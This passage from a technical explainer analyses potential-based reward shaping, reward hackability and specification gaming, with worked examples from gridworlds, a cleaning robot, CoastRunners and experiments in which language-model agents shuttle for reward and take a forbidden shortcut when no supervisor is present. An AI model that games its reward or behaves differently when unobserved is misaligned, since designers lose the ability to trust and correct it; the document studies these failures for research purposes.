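A designer might write the shaping reward as Φ(s') − Φ(s), without γ, to avoid penalizing small amounts of progress. Müller and Kudenko show that the correct formula does penalize them when potentials are positive. At γ = 0.99, for example, a step that raises the potential from 10 to 10.05 gets a shaping reward of about −0.05, and the potential has to rise by more than about 0.1 for the shaping reward to be positive. Without γ, every step forward gets a bonus, and stepping back brings an equal penalty.

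Leaving the discount factor out of the shaping formula can bring the exploit back, because the agent still discounts later rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back. It gains 10, then loses 10 one step later, but that loss is worth only 9.9 at the start. Each loop therefore yields a net gain of 0.1. Under the correct formula, the initial gain is 9.9 and the loop yields nothing.

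Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') to the correct shaping reward at every step, so the agent gets extra reward for being in a promising state. The robot in B, next to the goal worth 5, now has a reason to stay there forever, even with no time limit. Each step of waiting gives it 10 − 10 = 0, and entering the goal gives it 5 − 10 = −5. With the correct formula, each step of waiting gives it −0.1, for a discounted total of −10 if it waits forever, so it enters the goal.

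The γ in the shaping term must also be the same discount factor that the agent uses in its updates, as Devlin and Kudenko (2011) specify in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the shaping code uses 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, waiting in B still gives a shaping reward of −0.1 per step, but the agent values waiting forever at only −1. It therefore waits, because −1 is better than −5.

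The opposite mismatch can keep an agent from heading for the goal. Suppose the shaping code uses a discount factor of 0.9 while the agent uses 0.99, and the goal, worth 5, lies at the end of six cells with potential 10 each. From a starting cell with potential 0, walking to the goal has a return of about −0.56, while staying put earns 0.

The designer can make a related mistake by comparing training runs on their undiscounted shaped reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's shortest-path potential runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so with γ = 0.99 an agent that never leaves the start gets +0.01 per step. This is harmless after discounting, but without discounting it adds up to 3.24 over a 324-step episode. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps totals only about 2, including the task reward, so the comparison would rank it below the agent that stayed at the start.

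### Unbounded potentials and clipped charges

An agent can also avoid ever giving back its shaping rewards if the potential grows faster than discounting shrinks it, as on the number line in the previous section. Growth by a fixed amount per step is slow enough to be safe, but growth of 2% per step is not at γ = 0.99, because 1.02 × 0.99 is greater than 1. An agent that starts at a potential of 1 and keeps walking has gained about 1.65 in discounted shaping rewards after 100 steps and about 130 after 500. Entering a terminal state would drop that total to −1, so the agent has a reason never to finish. Bahrpeyma treats the requirement of a bounded potential, like the rule for terminal states, as a later qualification of the 1999 theorem, not part of it.

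A designer might clip negative shaping rewards to zero to avoid punishing an agent that has to step back before it can go forward. The agent then gains reward when the potential rises but loses none when it falls, which is the same kind of one-sided bonus that made the cyclist ride in circles.

The robot in B shows how much these mistakes differ in size. Suppose it can also step back to a state A with potential 0, and γ is again 0.99. Its returns are:

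| Shaping | Enter the goal | Wait in B | Shuttle between B and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct formula | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| Correct formula, 20-step limit, final potential kept | −5 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| γ left out | −5 | 0 | −5.03 |
| Negative shaping rewards clipped | 5 | 0 | 492 |

Leaving out γ makes waiting worth 5 more than finishing, though this mistake would do no damage here if the goal were worth more than 10. Clipping makes shuttling worth almost 490 more than finishing. A larger goal reward would be a poor defense against clipping, since it would have to be nearly a hundred times as large.

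### Several agents

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so there is no single ranking of policies to preserve. The usual substitute is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. The telescoping argument still holds because, if the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes all of one agent's returns from a given starting state by the same amount. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same result and allowed each agent its own potential. They also proved the converse, that any other form of shaping reward may change the equilibria of some game.

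This guarantee is weaker than the single-agent one because a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which leads to a reward of 9, and a risky one, where the agents get 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Miscoordination is not an equilibrium, since the first agent could switch to the safe branch.

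Each version of the game ran 100 times, for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate for the reward of 10 in 72% of runs. They always did so with a potential that rose toward the coordinated outcome, but never with one that rose toward the miscoordinated outcome. That misleading potential kept them from the best equilibrium, but they settled on the safe branch rather than miscoordinating. A bonus of 30 for entering the miscoordinated state, with no penalty for leaving, made them miscoordinate consistently.

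Devlin and Kudenko's proof assumes that play goes on forever. Grześ showed that if the game stops after two steps, a potential can create the false equilibrium too. Suppose the miscoordinated state has a potential of M and all other states have a potential of 0. Without discounting, miscoordinating is worth M − 10 to each agent. If M exceeds 20, this is more than the 10 for coordinating and the 9 for the safe branch, so neither agent gains by changing its policy. Coordination also stops being an equilibrium, because either agent can do better by no longer matching the other.

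Lu and colleagues had required zero potentials at terminal states but had not explained why, and Devlin and Kudenko had not considered the question. Their experiment apparently avoided the problem because its episodes lasted three steps. The agents acted once more after reaching an outcome, so the shaping reward subtracted that outcome's potential before the episode ended.

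## Which exploits does shaping leave in place?

If a designer avoids all of these mistakes, shaping changes no comparison between policies, including those the designer would like to change. Because V' = V − Φ, every policy loses the same amount from a given start. If episodes begin in different states, every policy loses the same amount on average, so the whole ordering still stands, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. An exploit that beats the intended behavior by 0.1 under the task reward still beats it by 0.1 under the shaped reward, and if the two tie under the task reward, they also tie under the shaped one.

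The corridor robot with the contact switch can earn 1 from cell 4 by brushing the switch, or 0.9 by docking properly, because lining up with the pins takes an extra step. The designer might try to make lining up more attractive by giving the lined-up position a potential of 5 and cell 4 a potential of 0. Lining up then brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the next step, onto the pins, brings 1 − 5 = −4. The discounted total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, as before, and brushing the switch still earns 1. With a potential of 50, the two steps bring 45 and −49, which again comes to 0.9 after discounting. The robot may line up more often early in training because the bonus arrives before the penalty, but it goes back to the switch once it has learned the value of both steps.

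### Comparing behaviors without the shaping

A simple test for any known exploit is therefore to remove every shaping term and compare what the exploit and the intended behavior earn under the task reward alone. If the intended behavior earns more, the shaping caused the problem and a potential can fix it. The cyclist is an example, because riding in circles earns nothing without the direction bonus. If the exploit earns at least as much as the intended behavior, no potential can fix it.

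*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds that make this comparison easy. In every world the agent sees a reward. Some worlds also have a *performance function* that differs from the reward, is hidden from the agent, and scores what the designers want. In one world, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and loses nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time.

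In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the long way earns 41, and the shortcut earns 47 when the supervisor is absent. An agent that takes the shortcut only then averages 44, while one that behaves as intended averages 41. Potential-based shaping can't close this gap of 3 because it comes from the task reward.

In another of these worlds, the agent waters tomatoes and gets a reward for each one that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. The bucket already brings the maximum reward, so the agent can't earn more by watering.

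The test works only for exploits that someone has already seen or thought of, but a designer would prefer to know in advance that a proxy reward has no exploits.

### When is a proxy safe from every exploit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this question precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π' with

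J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

In other words, some switch from one policy to another is an improvement under one reward and a deterioration under the other. If no such switch exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. Two policies may still be equal under one reward and unequal under the other, but the rewards never rank them in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no combination that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the attic, bedroom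 and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

These proxies are safe only if the robot makes definite choices. If it can also act at random, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen ranks a worse policy above a better one. A policy that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner.

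In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The abstract mentions only the first case, in which one reward is "constant", but potential-based shaping falls under the second.

The argument is simplest when the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of an episode and then stick to it. Take two unhackable rewards, neither of which gives every policy the same value, and mix a policy that is best under both with one that is worst under both. For any other policy π, some mixture is exactly as good as π under the first reward, and some mixture is exactly as good as π under the second. If the first mixture plays the best policy 60% of the time and the second plays it 80% of the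 time, then a 70% mixture beats π under the first reward and loses to it under the second, so the rewards would be hackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every π, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same way. The same conclusion holds for policies that randomize separately in each state, but the proof needs more geometry.

The result also holds for the set of all policies within some small distance of the best proxy return, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It fails only for sufficiently thin sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither indifferent among those policies nor equivalent to the original.

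When the shaping term F is potential-based, R and R + F rank policies identically, so neither is hackable with respect to the other. For the same reason, if R is a hackable proxy for the intended objective, R + F is hackable too, through exactly the same pairs of policies.

The definition is strict, perhaps too strict, as the paper acknowledges. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no learner would ever find those policies. The paper gives the example of a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change. Doing so would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which makes the proxy hackable but is no cause for worry. Hackable proxies also don't always lead to hacking in practice. In experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which the paper cites, five of nine hand-made proxies led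 to hacking.

### Which changes to a reward leave the ranking alone?

To get rid of an exploit that the task reward favors, a designer has to change the ranking, so it helps to know which changes can't do so. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states the full answer for a known environment and credits the proof to Skalse and Abate. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of three operations:

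- potential-based shaping with the agent's discount factor
- multiplication by a positive number
- redistribution of reward over chance outcomes

The last operation keeps the expected reward for each action the same but changes how that reward is divided among the possible next states. For an agent that maximizes expected return, a slot machine that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise is equivalent to one that pays 5 every time.

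Preserving only the optimal policies leaves much more freedom. Suppose three doors are worth 10, 5 and 4, and the designer adds a bonus of 2 to the third. The first door is still the best, but the other two have changed places, which matters if training stops before the agent has found the first. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterize this larger class of changes. The designer may give every state a new value, as long as the rewards are consistent with those values for the actions that were optimal before and fall short of them for all others. Their paper works out the permitted changes for several other quantities too:

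| What should stay the same | Changes that leave it alone |
|---|---|
| The optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| The ranking of all policies | Shaping, positive scaling, redistribution over chance outcomes |
| Preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | Shaping with one common potential for all start states, positive scaling, changes to transitions that never occur |
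| The action values Q | Redistribution over chance outcomes |

The third row needs a common potential because a person may compare trajectories that begin in different places. If one start has a potential of 10 and another has 0, shaping subtracts 10 points from every trajectory that begins at the first and nothing from those that begin at the second. Policies don't affect where trajectories start, so shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it may change which of the two trajectories scores higher.

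All of the changes in the table preserve the optimal policies, so none of them will remove an exploit that is optimal under the task reward. A repair that does remove such an exploit cannot be a safe transformation in this sense.

### The boat race

Leike and colleagues also built a grid world in which the exploit and the intended behavior earn the same reward. A boat moves around a square track of eight cells with a wall in the middle. The middle cell of each side has an arrow that points clockwise. The boat gets +3 whenever it enters an arrow cell in the clockwise direction and −1 for every step. An episode lasts 100 steps, without discounting. The designers want the boat to complete laps, so the hidden performance function measures net clockwise progress.

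A boat that starts in a corner and laps the track enters an arrow tile on every second step, so its rewards are 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. A boat that keeps stepping onto the first arrow tile and back to the corner gets the same rewards. Both earn 4 in eight steps and 50 in an episode. Because their rewards match at every step, their returns are equal under any discount factor.

We can explain the tie by splitting the arrow reward of 3 into two parts of 1.5. We can treat the first part as a reward for progress, which the boat gains by entering the arrow tile clockwise and would lose by stepping back. The second part rewards crossing between the corner and the arrow tile in either direction. Stepping back brings no arrow reward because the two parts cancel. Over eight steps, the lapping boat gets 6 for progress and 6 for four crossings, while the shuttling boat gets nothing for progress and 12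 for eight crossings.

Leike and colleagues correctly remark that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-based, but making it potential-based would not solve the problem. Without discounting, potential-based rewards sum to zero around any loop, whether a full lap or a step forward and back. If the arrow rewards came from a potential that is zero at the end of the episode, they would add up to the same total for every policy. The step penalty would also be the same for every policy, because every episode lasts 100 steps. Lapping, shuttling and pushing against a wall would therefore all earn the same total reward.

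Adding a lap counter to the state would distinguish the second lap from the first, so the potential could rise with every completed lap. But it would still have to fall to zero at the end of the episode, and the boat would then lose all the shaping reward it had gained from the increases. Letting the boat keep the final potential would amount to adding a reward for laps to the task reward.

If lapping is the task, the reward has to favor laps over shuttling back and forth. For example, the designer could subtract 3 from the boat's reward whenever it steps back from an arrow tile to the corner behind it. A lap would still earn 4, while eight steps of shuttling would total −8. This correction works by changing how the two behaviors rank, so it is not the kind of shaping that is guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

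### Finding loops with a potential

Jenner and colleagues treat shaping as the gradient of a potential, and one can also use their calculus to find loops that a reward favors. They prove that a reward comes from a bounded potential exactly when all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return.

A check for loops follows from this. Suppose a loop from state s takes L steps and its discounted rewards sum to C. Each repetition is worth γᴸ times the one before, so repeating the loop forever is worth

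C / (1 − γᴸ)

If the reward comes from a potential, this number is −Φ(s) for every loop through s. So if two loops through s give different numbers, the reward is not potential-based, and it favors the loop with the larger number.

Suppose the boat starts in a corner of the track and receives only the arrow payments, with γ = 0.99. Shuttling earns 3 every two steps, for a discounted total of 3 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 151. Lapping earns the same total, and pushing against the wall earns 0. The payments therefore fail the test. They also give the boat no reason to prefer laps to shuttling.

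They also show that a shaping reward is harmless in every task exactly when all policies are optimal under the shaping reward alone. One direction follows from a task with zero reward, where all policies are equally good and must remain so after shaping. A designer could therefore test the bonuses by training an agent on them alone, with the task reward switched off. If the agent learns to earn more than a randomly acting one from the same starting state, the bonuses are not potential-based, and its behavior is a candidate for a future exploit. If the agent learns nothing, that is only weak evidence that the bonuses are safe, since it may have failed to find the loop.

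Checking only short detours can be misleading. For example, suppose a reward gives +1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each counterclockwise step. Without discounting, any two two-step routes between the same cells earn the same amount, so stepping forward and back earns 0, as does stepping back and forward. Yet a full eight-step lap earns 8, which no potential allows. The guarantee for the two-step test assumes discounting. At γ = 0.99 the test detects the problem, but only by a small difference, since going forward and back earns 0.01 and going back and forward earns −0.01.

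Jenner and colleagues also show how to separate the potential-based part of a reward from the rest. They call a reward *divergence-free* if, for every state, the total reward on the moves out of it equals the total discounted reward on the moves into it. Every reward function on a finite set of states is the sum of a potential-based part and exactly one divergence-free remainder. The potential-based part can't affect the ranking of policies, so everything that does affect it, including exploits, is in the remainder. The reward of +1 and −1 for going around the track has no potential-based part. It is already divergence-free, because the rewards on the two moves out of each cell cancel, and so do those on the two moves in.

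*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses potential-based shaping to make a reward function easier to read, which helps when somebody inherits one and can't tell which terms were meant as hints. The method represents the potential as a neural network and searches for the version of the reward that is simplest by some chosen measure. The simplified reward ranks policies as the original does, so any exploit a person finds in it is also present in the original.

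### What agents do when the reward is indifferent

Lapping and shuttling earn the same visible reward in the boat race, so that reward does not determine which one an agent will learn. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with trained networks in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They trained ten agents on the hidden measure of progress, and all ten learned to lap. They then changed the networks' weights in small steps, looking for behavior as different as possible while holding the visible return roughly constant. Three of the ten agents ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, making no net progress.

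Language models have played the game too. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several models a text version of the grid, with episodes of 50 steps. The prompt listed the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. They also trained smaller models on the visible reward by reinforcement learning. The first two rows of this table are calculated from the rules, and the others are their averages:

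| Agent | Visible reward | Clockwise progress |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect lapping | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect shuttling | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), trained on the visible reward | about 22 | about 0 |

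Qwen3-235B-Thinking lapped the track almost perfectly. In one episode described in detail, GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop after step 36 and kept going even after it wrote in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Its average visible reward is well below 25, though, so it did not exploit the reward efficiently either. The trained models are the clearest case, because they scored near the floor before training and shuttled back and forth afterward.

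Çağatan and Zhao attribute the shuttling to a failure of exploration. They say the models settle on the first rewarding habit they find and never try the "globally optimal" policy of completing laps. Laps are optimal for the hidden measure, but they earn no more visible reward than shuttling. The training algorithm reinforces whichever attempts in a group earn more than the others, so it would not have favored a perfect lap over perfect shuttling even if a model had stumbled on one. More exploration might have produced some lapping models by luck, but not reliably.

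In the world with the absent supervisor, the exploit is strictly better than the intended behavior. A prompt that encouraged exploration by telling the model to consider unexplored regions delayed the unsafe shortcut, but the model still converged to the shortcut after finding it. This is expected if the visible reward favors the shortcut.

In Gallego's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash planned whole sequences of moves from a description of the boat race. By default, both lapped clockwise and earned 10 points of visible reward in twenty steps. Gallego then let the models revise their instructions after seeing the visible reward, and in the median run Claude ended up going the wrong way. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but it is better described as a mistake, because the visible reward it was supposed to exploit also fell, from 10 to −5.

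### The robot that hid the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a penalty as a remedy for specification gaming and incidentally combined a potential with a bad proxy. A simulated cleaning robot works on a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four of them and a disposal bin in another. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot's training reward is the change in this count. The true reward, which the robot never receives, is 1 for each unit delivered to the bin.

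Osei added potential-based shaping because the robot rarely found any reward by chance. The potential was minus the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot was carrying some, minus the distance it still had to travel by way of the bin. The potential therefore matched the intended behavior quite well, and the robot got a bonus for every step it took toward the bin with a full load.

It made no difference to what the robot finally learned. After 500 episodes of training, the sensor read 23 out of a possible 24, and the true reward was 0. The robot had covered two cells and delivered nothing. (The figures don't quite agree with each other. The grid starts with 20 clean cells, so a reading of 23 implies three changed cells, while Osei's accounting for this run lists two.)

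The test from the beginning of this section predicts the failure. Suppose the dirty cells and the bin are all three moves apart. A robot that covers dirt gains a point on the sensor every four steps. A robot that delivers each load before fetching the next gains a point every eight steps. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, covering all four cells is worth about 3.02, and cleaning them properly is worth about 2.40. The potential subtracts the same amount from both, so covering still scores higher.

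To fix this, Osei subtracted 2 from the reward each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it still held dirt when the episode ended. Covering dirt now earns 1 − 2 = −1, and the robot can't recover the penalty later, so this term does change the ranking. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, and the sensor again read 23.

The penalty was only part of the remedy. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. When an earlier version of the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations with newer experience, the robot's true performance fell back toward that of the first robot. The penalty made honest cleaning the better policy, but the robot apparently needed examples to find it. Both robots were trained and scored on one fixed layout, so it is unclear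 whether the remedy would work on another.

Osei writes that the final policy neither hid nor abandoned dirt. But the reported penalty count for that run is 1, and since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode holding a unit it never delivered.

The penalty was also unusually well informed. Osei proves that in this environment

sensor gain = true reward + number of penalized events

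because every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's hands. Subtracting 1 for each penalized event would therefore recover the undiscounted true reward exactly. The robot never saw the true reward, but the program that computed the penalty had to detect everything that separates it from the sensor reading. A designer who can do that already knows how the proxy fails. Osei notes that the identity depends on the robot carrying only one unit at a time and may not hold elsewhere.

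### Is the CoastRunners boat a shaping failure?

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI reported that a boat in CoastRunners circled and hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this behavior to badly designed shaping. Skalse and colleagues list it as an example of optimizing a proxy. Leike and colleagues, who use a simplified version of the boat race, describe the reward as misspecified. The first diagnosis implies that a potential could fix the problem, while the other two suggest that it could not.

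They disagree about which reward to treat as the task. In an invented example, hitting a block is worth 10 points and finishing the race is worth 100, with γ = 0.99. A boat that races hits a block every 20 steps and finishes after 100 steps. A boat that circles hits one every 10 steps, forever. The discounted total is about 71 for racing, of which 37 comes from finishing, and about 105 for circling.

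If the task is to finish and the blocks only guide the boat, racing earns 37 under the task reward and circling earns 0. The designer can replace the block rewards with a potential that rises along the course. This course has a finish line, unlike the endless track in the boat race, so progress toward the finish can be determined from the boat's state, provided the state also records which lap the boat is on. A circling boat would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way forward.

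If the game score is the task, the blocks are part of R. Circling then beats racing by about 34 points under every potential. The designer would have to change the score itself, for example by rewarding each block only once. Circling would then soon stop earning anything, and racing would still be worth 71.

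## Does the guarantee hold when the potential is learned or changes during training?

In the examples so far, the designer fixed the potential before training began. In many real problems nobody knows enough to do that, so a program estimates the potential and keeps updating it while the agent learns. If a state's potential changes between the agent's arrival and its departure, the two terms for that state may no longer cancel.

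### Keeping the number from arrival

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a changing potential is harmless if the program evaluates each state's potential at the time the agent visits that state. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t' is the time it arrived in s'. Suppose an agent passes through states a, b, c and d at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its discounted shaping rewards are:

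- γΦ(b, 1) − Φ(a, 0)
- γ²Φ(c, 2) − γΦ(b, 1)
- γ³Φ(d, 3) − γ²Φ(c, 2)

The terms for b and c cancel as they did with a fixed potential, leaving γ³Φ(d, 3) − Φ(a, 0). The potential of b before or after time 1 does not affect the sum.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the potentials on arrival in a, b and c are 0, 10 and 20, and d is a terminal state with potential 0. The three shaping rewards are 9, 8 and −20, and their discounted sum is 9 + 7.2 − 16.2 = 0. Suppose the program then lowers b's potential from 10 to 4 while the agent is there. If it subtracts the 10 that it used on arrival, the sum is still 0. If it looks up b again and subtracts 4, the second shaping reward is 14 and the sum is 5.4. A route to d that avoids b doesn't earn this extra reward, so the agent has a reason to go through b. If b's potential recovers before each visit and drops during it, the agent can collect the extra reward every time.

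A programmer can easily make this mistake by looking up both s and s' in the latest version of the potential after every step. Each shaping reward then has the correct form, but the program uses one version of the potential for arriving in b and another for leaving it.

Devlin and Kudenko found that agents in a maze learned the shortest route, which takes 41 steps, even though the potential never settled. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a cell, the program drew a new potential for that cell, either between 0 and 50 or between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal. The second version encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, agents learned the route with both versions, though more slowly than without shaping. Before 2012, some researchers had thought that an agent could not settle on a policy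 until its reward function had settled. Devlin and Kudenko trace that view to Laud's 2004 thesis.

They also ran a two-agent coordination game in which the random potentials were often larger than the real rewards. The agents never settled on the miscoordinated outcome, even when its potential was always higher than that of any other state. They found the best outcome more often than unshaped agents, which found it in fewer than 10% of cases. The random rewards evidently made the shaped agents explore more.

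### Which problem keeps its best policy?

At any moment, potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s, t). But a learner estimates those values at different times, and the potential may change in between. Suppose two actions in a state are worth 5 and 8. The learner tries the first when the state's potential is 0 and records 5. It tries the second when the potential is 10 and records −2, so it now prefers the worse action.

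These errors average out if the learner keeps trying both actions and the potential is unrelated to which one it tries. This happened in the maze, where the potentials were drawn at random. The agent learned roughly as if each cell had its average potential, with a lot of noise added. With draws between 0 and 50, that average is 25 in every cell and carries no information about the goal, so shaping unsurprisingly slowed the agent down.

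The errors may not average out if the potential depends on the learner itself. Bahrpeyma sorts changing potentials by what they depend on. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, we can add time to the state, and the shaped problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. The same works for some summaries of experience, such as visit counts. But if the potential depends on the learner's network weights, stored experience or current policy, those have to be part of the state too.

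One can still state a guarantee for this larger process, which includes the learner's internals. In the example with two actions, the estimates 5 and −2 would belong to different states of that process because the potential was different each time, so choosing an action would never involve comparing them. An ordinary learner compares them because it observes only the original state. Bahrpeyma therefore warns that a guarantee for the larger process does not imply that the best policies of the original task remain optimal. People often call both guarantees "policy invariance", but a designer who wants to rule out exploits needs the one for the original task.

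### A guarantee that failed

An expert often knows which actions to encourage without knowing what each state is worth. "Go right or down" is useful advice on a grid whose goal is in the bottom right corner, but a plain bonus for those moves can lead the agent to go in loops to collect it repeatedly. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such bonus into a potential automatically in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015).

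Call the expert's bonus A(s, a). While the agent learns its usual action values, the program learns a second table Φ(s, a), using −A as the reward. Once this table has settled, it satisfies the Bellman equation for the agent's policy, which on average says

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

where a' is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

The left side looks like a potential-based shaping reward, except that the potential now depends on the action as well as the state. The right side is the bonus the expert wanted to give, so the agent receives that bonus as a difference of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the best policy does not change if the second table starts at zero.

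The 1999 theorem already gave reason to doubt this. Its necessity half implies that if the shaping reward ends up equal to an arbitrary bonus, some bonuses will change the best policy in some tasks.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, located the error. The original derivation adds up the shaping rewards from time 0, which leaves −Φ₀(s, a), and this is zero if the table starts at zero. But that sum describes only the very first action of the whole training run. For an action at a later time t, the leftover term is the current entry in the table:

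Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

By then the entries are no longer zero, and they differ between actions, so the action with the highest Q' may not be the one with the highest Q. A potential that depends only on the state avoids this problem because the leftover is the same for every action and can't affect the choice.

The experiments in the 2015 paper did not reveal the problem because they tested only helpful advice from the expert. On a 20 × 20 grid, an agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop, while an agent using the new method learned faster than one without advice. In the second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, and the method beat four alternatives.

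Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid with a discount factor of 0.3. Entering the goal earned a reward of 1, and the expert gave a bonus of 1 for moving away from it. An agent next to the goal can enter it for a return of 1, or it can keep stepping away and coming back forever. Stepping back and forth earns the expert's bonus on every other step, for a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. So if the shaping reward reproduces the expert's bonus, the agent should prefer never to enter the goal.

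In results averaged over 50 runs, the agent using the 2015 method failed to learn the best policy. Raising the initial rate of random actions from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help, so the failure was not due to a lack of exploration.

Given the formula for Q', the obvious correction is to add Φₜ(s, a) back when choosing an action. With this change, the agent learned the best policy despite the bad expert. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a time lag. Good advice makes the entries in the second table more and more negative, because the table learns from −A. The action values still reflect older, less negative entries, while the correction adds the newest one, so the advised action looks worse than it is.

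### PIES

Their replacement is called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, and it leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its action values Q from the task reward only. It still learns the second table Φ from the advice, but uses it only to choose actions. When it isn't exploring, it picks the action that maximizes

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ comes from the negative of the advice, −Φ is the total advice bonus the agent can expect after taking the action. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which only the task reward matters.

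Suppose the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.3, and a bad expert's advice adds 2 to the wrong one. At the start, the wrong action scores higher, 2.3 to 1. With C = 5, ξ has fallen to 0.2 by the fifth episode, and the right action scores higher, 1 to 0.7. With C = 50, the right action doesn't score higher until the 34th episode.

PIES learned the best policy on the small grid with the bad expert. With a good expert, it learned a little faster than an unadvised agent on the small grid, and its advantage was clearer on the 20 × 20 grid and in the pole-balancing task. The comparison somewhat favors PIES because Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice. On the small grid, they set C to 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, but a designer who can't tell which kind of expert they have would have to guess. A wrong guess lengthens training but doesn't change what the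 agent should eventually learn.

The guarantee also differs in kind from that of Ng and colleagues. Bahrpeyma lists a 2022 version of this work among methods that recover the original solution in the limit, as the advice's influence disappears. A potential preserves the ranking of policies throughout training, whereas a PIES agent may, by design, follow bad advice until ξ is small enough. This difference matters if training takes place on a real robot.

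### Old rewards in a replay buffer

Many modern algorithms store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and learn from each one many times. If the potential has changed since the agent made a transition, the designer must decide what to do with the old shaping reward.

Take a stored move from s to s', with γ = 0.9. When the agent made it, the potentials of s and s' were 10 and 20, so the shaping reward was 18 − 10 = 8. Since then, the potentials have changed to 4 and 30. Suppose the learner's estimate for s' has already adjusted to the new potential and is V(s') − 30. The learning target for the move is then

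R + F + 0.9 × (V(s') − 30)

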